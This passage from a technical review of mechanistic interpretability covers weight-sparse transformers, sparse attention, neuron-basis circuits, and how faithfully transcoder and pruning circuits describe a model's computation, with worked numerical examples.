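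The strongest connections in the sparse-to-sparse method seem to be mostly between latents for the same concept in adjacent layers, which is the kind Staircase SAEs aim to simplify. In GPT-2 large, the researchers took 50 latents at layer 17 and paired each with its strongest target in the next layer. One language model described the latents, and another judged that 72 per cent of the pairs represented the same concept. The figure was 48 per cent for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and 2 per cent for random pairs. In one chain, a latent for favourable judgements such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. Such chains make a feature easy to follow, but they reveal little about how the model computed it at layer 14. A few other chains are more informative. In one of them, a latent for speech splits into a latent for what someone said and another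 for who said it.

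## Sparse connections in the model's own weights, attention and neurons

Dictionaries with few connections describe a model whose own connections are dense. An alternative is to train a sparse model, in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then takes input from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, whatever the text, and there is no dictionary to add reconstruction error.

### Training with most weights at zero

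Gao and colleagues trained small weight-sparse transformers on Python code generated by larger language models. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Training started with all the weights, and the fraction kept usually fell steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end.

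A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still computes a gradient for it. Suppose a matrix may keep only its two largest entries. If an update leaves the two current entries at 0.50 and 0.03 and moves a third from zero to 0.04, the third is kept and the 0.03 is set to zero. In Drori's masks, a closed connection has a stored parameter that can gradually rise again over many steps. Here, the weight itself restarts from zero each time it is removed, although the optimiser's running averages still contain some information about earlier gradients.

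The model deliberately keeps one dense part, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adjusts the output according to the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which. Like the unmasked embedding term in Drori's dictionaries, the table is large but easy to read.

### From a sparse model to a circuit

To find the weights behind a particular behaviour, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two completions. For each task, they used learned masks to delete as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one coordinate where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Deleting a node means fixing it at its average activation over the training text. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the circuit's edges.

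At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Deleting the circuit's nodes and leaving everything else intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the model needs these nodes. (Drori later replicated the main results but argued, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, that the circuits may not match the model's true computations.)

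Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, probably because there are more possible positions for the nonzero weights and each neuron has fewer of them.

### How one model closes a string

The smallest circuit drawn in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It determines whether a Python string should end with a single or double quotation mark. The string begins with a bracket followed by one of the two marks, and each combination is a single token in the model's vocabulary.

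One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on both types of opening quote, so it detects the start of a string. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A much later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the second neuron's signal as its value, which is the information it moves. The last token's query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. A positive value then favours a double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

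The explanation covers the attention pattern, whereas attribution graphs and masked dictionaries take the pattern from the original model. The researchers also tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value over the whole training distribution raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

In another circuit, the model decides whether to close one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging the detector's output over the context. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens, but only 0.02 among a hundred. This led to the prediction that the full, unpruned model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

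### How many connections each node has in total

When announcing the work, Gao and colleagues called these circuits global rather than dependent on the datapoint. This is right within a task, because the same nodes and weights are used for every prompt and token. But pruning selected them for that task, so an account of a node that holds for all text also has to include its connections outside the circuit.

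For three circuits, Gao and colleagues counted every edge between the main components and the rest of the network:

| Task | Main components | All their edges | Average per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Closing nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |

The string circuit uses only 9 of its 41 edges, and the researchers are optimistic that one could work it out without data from the task. They are more doubtful about the other two circuits. The table leaves out the bracket circuit's less important components, which have another 1,217 edges.

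These averages count outputs as well as inputs, yet they are well below the median of about 100 inputs per latent in the dictionaries that Drori inspected. The comparison somewhat overstates the sparse models' advantage, because the researchers picked the three tasks that seemed simple. An edge also leads only to a coordinate of the residual stream, which many earlier neurons may write to. A neuron that reads five coordinates, each written by twenty earlier neurons, depends on up to a hundred neurons.

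### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip, which can handle scattered weights, performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed hardware could not close this gap, because moving each weight separately takes extra wiring. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models.

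Size is a separate obstacle. They could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes this as a challenge. Because the explanations go down to single neurons, the circuits for complex behaviour in a capable model would also be extremely large.

### Bridges to an existing model

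Masked dictionaries have the advantage of applying to existing models. Gao and colleagues tried to get the same advantage by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which maps the dense model's activations $h_i^{d}$ to sparse-model activations, and a decoder $g_i$, which maps sparse-model activations back to dense ones. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual stream.

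One loss term trains the bridges to translate accurately in both directions. Two others make hybrids of the models give the same predictions as the dense model:

$$\sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{d},\; S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big) \;+\; \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{d},\; D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big)$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense model's output, and $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the parts of the sparse and dense models from layer $i$ onwards. In the first sum the computation starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one, and in the second it goes the other way. Counting attention and MLPs separately, a four-layer model has eight layers, so there are 256 ways to mix sparse and dense layers. Training covers only the mixtures that switch between the models once.

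This resembles Drori's scheme, with the sparse model taking the place of the masked pass. However, the sparse model has its own attention patterns, and its connections are ordinary weights.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote. They found the coordinate in the sparse model that represents the quote type, calculated the change that would make the quote look like a single one, and used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second task, they changed a coordinate that represents lines of code ending in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

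So the bridges can find directions that influence the dense model. This falls well short of explaining the dense model's circuits, because both tests change one feature and measure only the output. The sparse model could share these features with the dense model but combine them differently. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest that bridging on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal, would take fewer resources than covering everything.

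### Can a single weight be explained?

If the connections in weight-sparse models are readable on all text, we should be able to say what an individual weight is for. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested a modest version of this by examining when a weight matters.

They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then looked at the most affected places and wrote short Python functions to describe them, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a function $f$, the researchers let the weight work only where $f$ is true, and then only where it is false:

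$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

$\text{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $\Delta\text{CE}$ is the increase when the weight is removed on every token. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only on "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.3402, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only on all other tokens lowers the loss to 2.3408, inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, here 0.8, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. The description may cover at most half of all tokens, since otherwise the description "always" would score perfectly.

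The researchers tried up to 100 functions per weight, then scored the best one on text they hadn't used to choose it. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new samples had to pass reliably. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
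| Drori's sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model of the same stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The ICML workshop abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reported 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, matching the middle column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but makes the sparse models' relative lead much larger.

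The advantage of sparse models therefore looks real, though most of their nonzero weights have no reliable description. Many of those weights barely affect the loss, which makes them hard to score. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed in the sparse models. The descriptions are also limited to nearby tokens, so they can't express that a word refers to a person. The choice of language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

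One neuron in the code model, which responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights, comes close to what masked dictionaries are meant to provide. The pipeline found a separate description for each weight, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The descriptions cover when each weight matters, but not what the neuron does with it.

### Making attention sparse after pretraining

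Sparse weights don't make attention patterns sparse. For example, the head that counts brackets spreads its attention evenly over the context. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) instead leaves the weights dense and trains existing models to attend to fewer tokens.

They gave each attention head a gate for every pair of positions. The gate is open or closed at random, with a probability that depends on the query $q_t$ at the current position and the key $k_s$ at the earlier one:

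$$G_{ts} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\text{sigmoid}(q_t \cdot k_s)\big), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_s G_{ts}\,A_{ts}\,v_s$$

$A_{ts}$ is the usual attention weight and $v_s$ is the information at position $s$. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a chosen target. The penalty on open gates increases when the loss is below the target and decreases when it is above.

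GPT-2 small kept 0.22 per cent of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Training on a single GPU took one week for GPT-2 small and two weeks for OLMo-7B. Making attention sparse is far more practical than making weights sparse, and it works on a model a hundred times the size of the one Drori used.

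The circuits became smaller too. On several standard tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges to account for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the text, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the training and 9 after it.

### What sparse attention does for connections between latents

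Draye and colleagues also trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and built attribution graphs for ten prompts. An edge between two latents at different positions must pass through attention, usually through many heads. In the sparse version, explaining 90 per cent of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing which heads carry each edge took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

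For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence that latents for "large" had on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. With only five heads, the researchers could examine why these heads attended to "large". The keys came mainly from latents for "large" and "opposite", and the queries from latents that respond to bracketed tokens. Attribution graphs with frozen attention do not show why heads attend where they do, as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

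Sparse attention could also help with masked dictionaries. With Drori's masks, an attention latent can still read its few features at every position up to the current one. In the sparse OLMo, a head at a typical position in a 512-token text attends to only one or two tokens, so most of those contributions would disappear. Nobody seems to have tried combining the two methods.

The two kinds of sparsity differ because a gate depends on the query and the key, so it can be open on one text and closed on another. Gating shortens the explanation of a single prompt, but it doesn't fix one set of allowed connections between features for all prompts.

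The training also changes the model. On two tasks, only 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same before and after training. Within a head, 5 to 10 per cent of the strongest attention edges matched, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues intend this change, because they want the computation to become simpler. A circuit from the sparse model is therefore a poor guide to the original, but that matters less if one can deploy the sparse model instead.

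### Fixed connections between queries and keys

A dictionary can also describe how a head decides where to attend. Before the softmax, the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ is a product of the two residual streams with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. Writing each stream as a sum of latents gives, apart from biases, scaling and reconstruction error,

$$x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big)\,a_j(s)$$

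where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are decoder vectors. The bracket is a virtual weight for a pair of latents, one on the query side and one on the key side, and is the same for every text. A mask over these brackets would make the connections sparse and input-independent, much as in Drori's method. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites an attempt from 2024 to learn such a mask, and proposes a way to find query-key features without training a dictionary at all.

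*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gets a similar table by splitting the query and key matrices themselves into simple parts. Each pair of parts has a fixed coefficient, so one can study a head without choosing a text. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plotted the interactions between latents active at two positions of an example text and found them quite sparse, which is some evidence that few pairs matter at a time.

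Such a mask would fill the largest gap in Drori's near-standalone model, but every head would need its own table. With dictionaries of 4,096 latents on each side, each table has 16.8 million entries, or about 800 million in total for the 48 heads of Pythia-70M. The softmax also brings back some density, because raising one token's score lowers the attention all the others receive.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

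The case for dictionaries rests on the belief that a model's own neurons are poor units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because those comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before that mixing, where the nonlinearity acts on each number separately. This made their circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

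A better way of ranking neurons closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs. The usual method, integrated gradients, can be noisy in deep models. The researchers instead fixed parts of the nonlinearities at their values on the given text, much as attribution graphs freeze attention and layernorm, and computed one derivative through the simplified model. They then tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

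The main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". When about 200 neurons could vary and all others were fixed at their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. Fixing those 200 and letting the others vary removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits built from SAEs trained on MLP outputs were about the same size.

Some of the neurons were also meaningful. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers traced 257 neurons and selected 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to those Anthropic's researchers had found with a CLT in another model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the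 state instead of its capital.

If these results hold up more widely, dictionaries will need to show a benefit over neurons. Neurons need no extra training, have no reconstruction error, and can't be split by a dictionary into many narrow versions. Arora and colleagues recommend that every new dictionary method include a comparison with neurons. Drori's masks have not yet been compared with filtered SAEs, and a comparison with neurons would be a natural addition to that test.

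### Few neurons, many connections

Most of this evidence concerns how many neurons a circuit needs, and the connections between those neurons look much less sparse. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and kept only the strongest edges. They needed about 100,000 edges, or about 100 per neuron, to retain just over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb. The median latent in Drori's inspected run had as many edges for all text as each neuron had here, on average, for one narrow grammatical task.

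These edges also depend on the text. Arora and colleagues define their circuits for each input, and count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. The virtual weights between neurons are fixed, but nothing in ordinary training makes them sparse. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so there are about 205 million pairs of neurons between any two layers. Each pair has two virtual weights, because Llama's MLPs are gated and each neuron has two sets of input weights.

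Later work has strengthened the case for neurons as units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers can study networks without untangling them first. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which again points to long lists of inputs.

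The number of neurons active at once is also disputed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse and predictable units. Their sparsity figures come from one model, where keeping only about 8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts on each token raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Allowing the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Predicting every token well evidently takes far more neurons than choosing between two verb forms.

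None of these studies counts how many earlier neurons a given neuron depends on across all text. The nearest evidence is the single-weight test, where only 0.4 per cent of the weights in Pythia-70M had a reliable description. But those weights connect neurons to coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning in a dense model. The virtual weights from neuron to neuron might be easier to explain. One could test this by learning a mask over them, without a dictionary, and measuring how few connections are enough to preserve the model's predictions. The neurons could not adapt to the mask as Drori's latents do, so the result would also be a baseline for measuring how much that adaptation helps.

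## Whether a sparse circuit describes what the model computes

A mask can leave a small, readable circuit that preserves the model's predictions but describes a different mechanism from the one the model uses. Similarly, two sorting programs return the same list even if one swaps neighbouring items and the other sorts each half of the list and merges them. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's mechanism matches the model's. It is hard to measure in a language model because nobody knows the true mechanism, so the clearest cases of unfaithful circuits come from toy models that researchers built themselves.

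### Two steps rewritten as one

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers, which add their outputs to a residual stream. One layer computes

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

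and the next computes the answer from these:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. $g$ and $h$ depend on $c$ and $d$ in the same way. The sum therefore reaches 2, and $i$ becomes 1, only if both XORs are true.

The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four were active when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the values that should be zero. The CLT's circuit therefore runs straight from the inputs to the answer, whereas the network computes the answer from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Ordinary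 transcoders, one for each layer, captured this intermediate step correctly, since the second one read only those four values.

The model and the CLT's circuit respond differently when we erase $e$ from the stream before the second layer reads it. With $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. Erasing $e$ lowers $i$ to $\text{ReLU}(1-1)=0$ in the model. In the CLT's circuit, $i$ stays at 1 because a first-layer latent has already written that value.

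One commenter on the work asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1, because they saw predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as the point of faithfulness. For example, with $a=3$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, $e$ is 3, so $i$ is 2 even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. Nothing in the CLT's training would lead it to reproduce this result. The researchers agreed that a faithful circuit should work on new inputs, but replied that this isn't enough, because two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The commenter was content to ignore a difference that never leads to a wrong prediction. The two positions are closer if predictions about interventions count too, since erasing an intermediate total would affect the two methods differently.

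Another commenter suspected that a one-layer CLT could be faithful, since a single MLP layer could compute the whole function. The researchers replied that such a CLT could not be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps and a CLT is meant to reveal how the model solved the task.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

A strong enough penalty on active latents would favour a lookup table over a copy of the network's five neurons, according to a simple count that isn't in the paper. A dictionary that copied the neurons would have three active latents on the four inputs that make the expression true, one on the eight inputs where a single XOR is true, and none on the remaining four, for an average of 1.25 per input. A lookup table with a separate latent for each of the 12 inputs that activate anything would average 0.75. The CLT that the researchers examined most closely had about two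 active latents per input, so the count explains why the penalty favours a lookup table but not the exact solution that training found.

The researchers emphasise a different cost. Once a first-layer latent is active, letting it write to later layers as well is cheap. Under TopK it is free, because TopK limits only the number of active latents. Anthropic's penalty also takes account of the decoder vectors, but it joins all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses the length of that:

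$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell}\big\|w^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}}\big\|^2}$$

If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers, the joint length is about 3.2, whereas ten latents that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 10. Fitting a deep computation into early layers usually takes more latents, but inactive latents add nothing to either penalty.

One remedy is to add up the lengths separately, so that ten decoder vectors incur the same penalty as ten latents. The researchers considered this the most promising fix but had not tried it. A commenter who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training, though steps within that range could still be merged.

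### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should have unusually many active latents. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and otherwise matching settings. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

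They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the predicted token built up steadily over the layers, but with a CLT nearly all of it came from the first two layers. The two sets of dictionaries came from different projects, so differences in training may explain part of this contrast.

Gemma continues the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, one group of latents promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb latents were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", both in the MIT licence and in one the researchers had made up. The CLT had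 no counterpart to the verb latents, and its circuit ran mostly from latents in the first two layers that respond to particular tokens or are almost always active. Someone with only the CLT would conclude that Gemma has simply memorised the licence, while someone with the per-layer transcoders would conclude that it combines general grammar with a little memorisation.

The steering results favour the second account, because the verb latents affect the output. But they don't establish what happens on the real licence, and the researchers concede that the CLT could be right in this case. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports some independent evidence, which it calls preliminary, from two public CLTs. The more a latent relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron of the original model, with correlations between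 −0.59 and −0.93. But a feature that the model really builds up over several layers could produce the same pattern.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

Per-layer transcoders can't skip a layer, but they can still misrepresent what happens within one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

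$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The coordinates are independent, and most of the training inputs are random. On such data a transcoder finds the right latents, one for each sign of each coordinate. Olah then repeated one input $p$, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now developed a latent for that input, which adds to the output

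$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, $p\cdot x$ is 3 on the repeated input, so the latent correctly adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. The latent is off if only one of the three coordinates is 1. The repeated input therefore activates one latent instead of three, and the ordinary latents for those coordinates shift to stay off on $p$.

The output is correct, but the transcoder has made three independent coordinates depend on one another. If the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.8, the true outputs are 0.8, 1 and 1, but the new latent gives 0.8 for all three.

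Olah found that latents memorise an input only when it is repeated and there is a penalty on active latents, and that the product of the repetition and the penalty determines how much they memorise. Both conditions are normal for language-model dictionaries. Web text, for example, contains many repeated licences and notices. A latent for a repeated passage can be faithful if the model has memorised the passage too, so finding one isn't proof of an error.

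### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

The absolute-value network and its unfaithful transcoder agree on $p$ but have different Jacobians there. For the first three coordinates, the network's table of derivatives has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Olah therefore tried adding the difference to the loss:

$$\big\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\big\|_F^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\big\|^2$$

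The left side sums the squared differences between all the entries, which gives 6 in this example. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute, but the right side gives the same number on average if $v$ is a random vector with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. Each sample of $v$ needs only a product with the Jacobian, which takes little compute.

The penalty removed the memorised latent, although the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. This penalty is the reverse of the sensitivity penalty in Jacobian SAEs, which makes derivatives small whether or not the model's own are. Olah also warns that a transcoder could lower the penalty by using latents with large weights and strongly negative biases, which add steep slopes while barely activating. Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable either. If a feature is spread over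 ten neurons that also serve other features, activating it switches on all ten, and the Jacobian then includes slopes that belong to the other features. Olah describes the whole note as very preliminary.

Real transcoders match the slopes poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated the two Jacobians as lists of numbers and measured the cosine between them, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3. Nearly all the agreement came from latents that closely copy a single neuron, which reached about 0.3 on their own. All the other latents together reached only about 0.05. Interference between neurons may account for part of the shortfall, but in late layers, using only the model's most active neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder, without any training.

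*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a transformer designed so that each MLP output is a known sum of a few vectors, which allows a dictionary's vectors to be compared with the true ones. The average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6 per cent higher for transcoder vectors than for SAE vectors. This supports using transcoders to describe computation, at least in a model whose MLPs are already sparse.

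### Circuits that pruning puts together

Choosing a small part of a model can also produce an unfaithful circuit, even without a dictionary. In February 2026, Drori examined the circuits that Gao and colleagues' pruning method finds in weight-sparse transformers trained on simple stories. That method learns a mask over the nodes. Earlier work had found that masks can make even untrained networks do well at vision tasks, so a successful mask needn't reflect anything the network learned.

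One of Drori's tasks was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita was at the store," with "he" or "she". A circuit of about ten nodes was enough. Drori then changed the right answers to nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The real task needed fewer nodes, so circuit size carries some information, but a circuit of 30 nodes is not by itself evidence that the model performs the task.

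The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, the head used for pronouns attends strongly to the name. One pruned circuit contained no queries or keys for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes that supplied the head's information were strongly active only on names. A reader of the circuit would not see that the head attends to the name in the full model.

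Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its value at the end of a sentence did not predict which kind it was. Labelling nodes by their behaviour in the pruned model would therefore misdescribe the original.

Finally, Drori tested whether the circuits generalise. Each prompt named two people, and the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they were the same, so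 it must mostly have been matching the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender prompts, which means that they had found the wrong rule, choosing the opposite of the second person's gender.

Layernorm can let a pruned circuit reach the right answer in a way the full model does not. Suppose a node adds 0.5 in the direction of the right answer to a residual stream whose typical size is 10. The final layernorm scales that down to 0.05. If pruning removes most of the stream and its size drops to 1, the 0.5 stays 0.5, so the node's effect is ten times as large. Freezing the layernorm scales at their original values prevents this. With the scales frozen, the circuits were much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger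 model but worse in the smaller one, so freezing is not a complete fix.

These findings are evidence of problems with the pruning method, but they don't settle whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. They also don't apply exactly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who replaced deleted nodes with their average activations. Drori replaced them with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori also expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because pruning an attribution graph doesn't directly optimise the loss, but hadn't checked this.

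### Deleting parts at random or in the worst combination

A commenter on Drori's study blamed the practice of deleting everything outside the circuit at once. In a large network, one can often find nodes that each affect the output but whose effects cancel when they are all deleted together. Suppose nodes A, B and C add 2, −2 and 3 to the score of the right answer. Deleting A and B together leaves the score at 3, so C looks like the whole circuit, even though deleting only A lowers the score to 1 and deleting only B raises it to 5. The commenter recommended deleting random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible. The commenter also suspected that recent neuron circuits have the same problem, but hadn't verified this.

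*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds this test into training. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, and an auxiliary network gives each part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. Training multiplies each part by a number $m$ between $g$ and 1, so a part with importance 1 is left unchanged, while a part with importance 0 may be kept, scaled down or removed. The model's output should hardly change for any permitted combination of these multipliers. Under this rule A and B both count as important, because removing only one of them would change the output.

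There are far too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some random ones and some chosen by gradient ascent to maximize the error. The two kinds can produce very different errors. For example, if there are 200 irrelevant parts, half adding 0.1 to a score and half subtracting 0.1, deleting each with a probability of one half typically moves the score by about 0.7, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary that deletes only the positive parts lowers it by 10.

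The same example suggests that an adversary can be too strict. If the 200 contributions are interference that the model doesn't use, breaking the output by lining them up reveals little about the model's mechanism. The reply recommended limiting the adversary, for example by making it choose one combination for a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit the noise on each input.

In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the decomposition withstood only a moderate adversarial attack. Its divergence from the model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The researchers don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, but there is no agreed number of steps that a decomposition must withstand to count as faithful. A search can also miss the worst case, so only a formal bound could rule out a larger divergence.

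### Training again with a different seed

If a circuit describes the model, retraining the dictionaries from a different random start should give much the same circuit. Li tested this with TopK SAEs at two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, the model that Drori used for the masks. Li represented the circuit as a table of derivatives of the later layer's latents with respect to the earlier layer's.

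Matching latents one to one between two seeds recovered only 22 per cent of the graph, measured by squared size. Only about a fifth of decoder vectors had a good single counterpart. Writing each vector of one dictionary as a combination of a few vectors from the other recovered 57 per cent. Li found that these combinations recovered 85 per cent of the graph of one seed's active latents from the other seed's full graph. That fell to 47 per cent when the other graph was also limited to its own active latents, as published graphs normally are.

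Adding back the tenth of inactive latents that were closest to being selected recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. The two graphs therefore have more in common than a comparison of their active latents suggests, although they represent what they share in different units.

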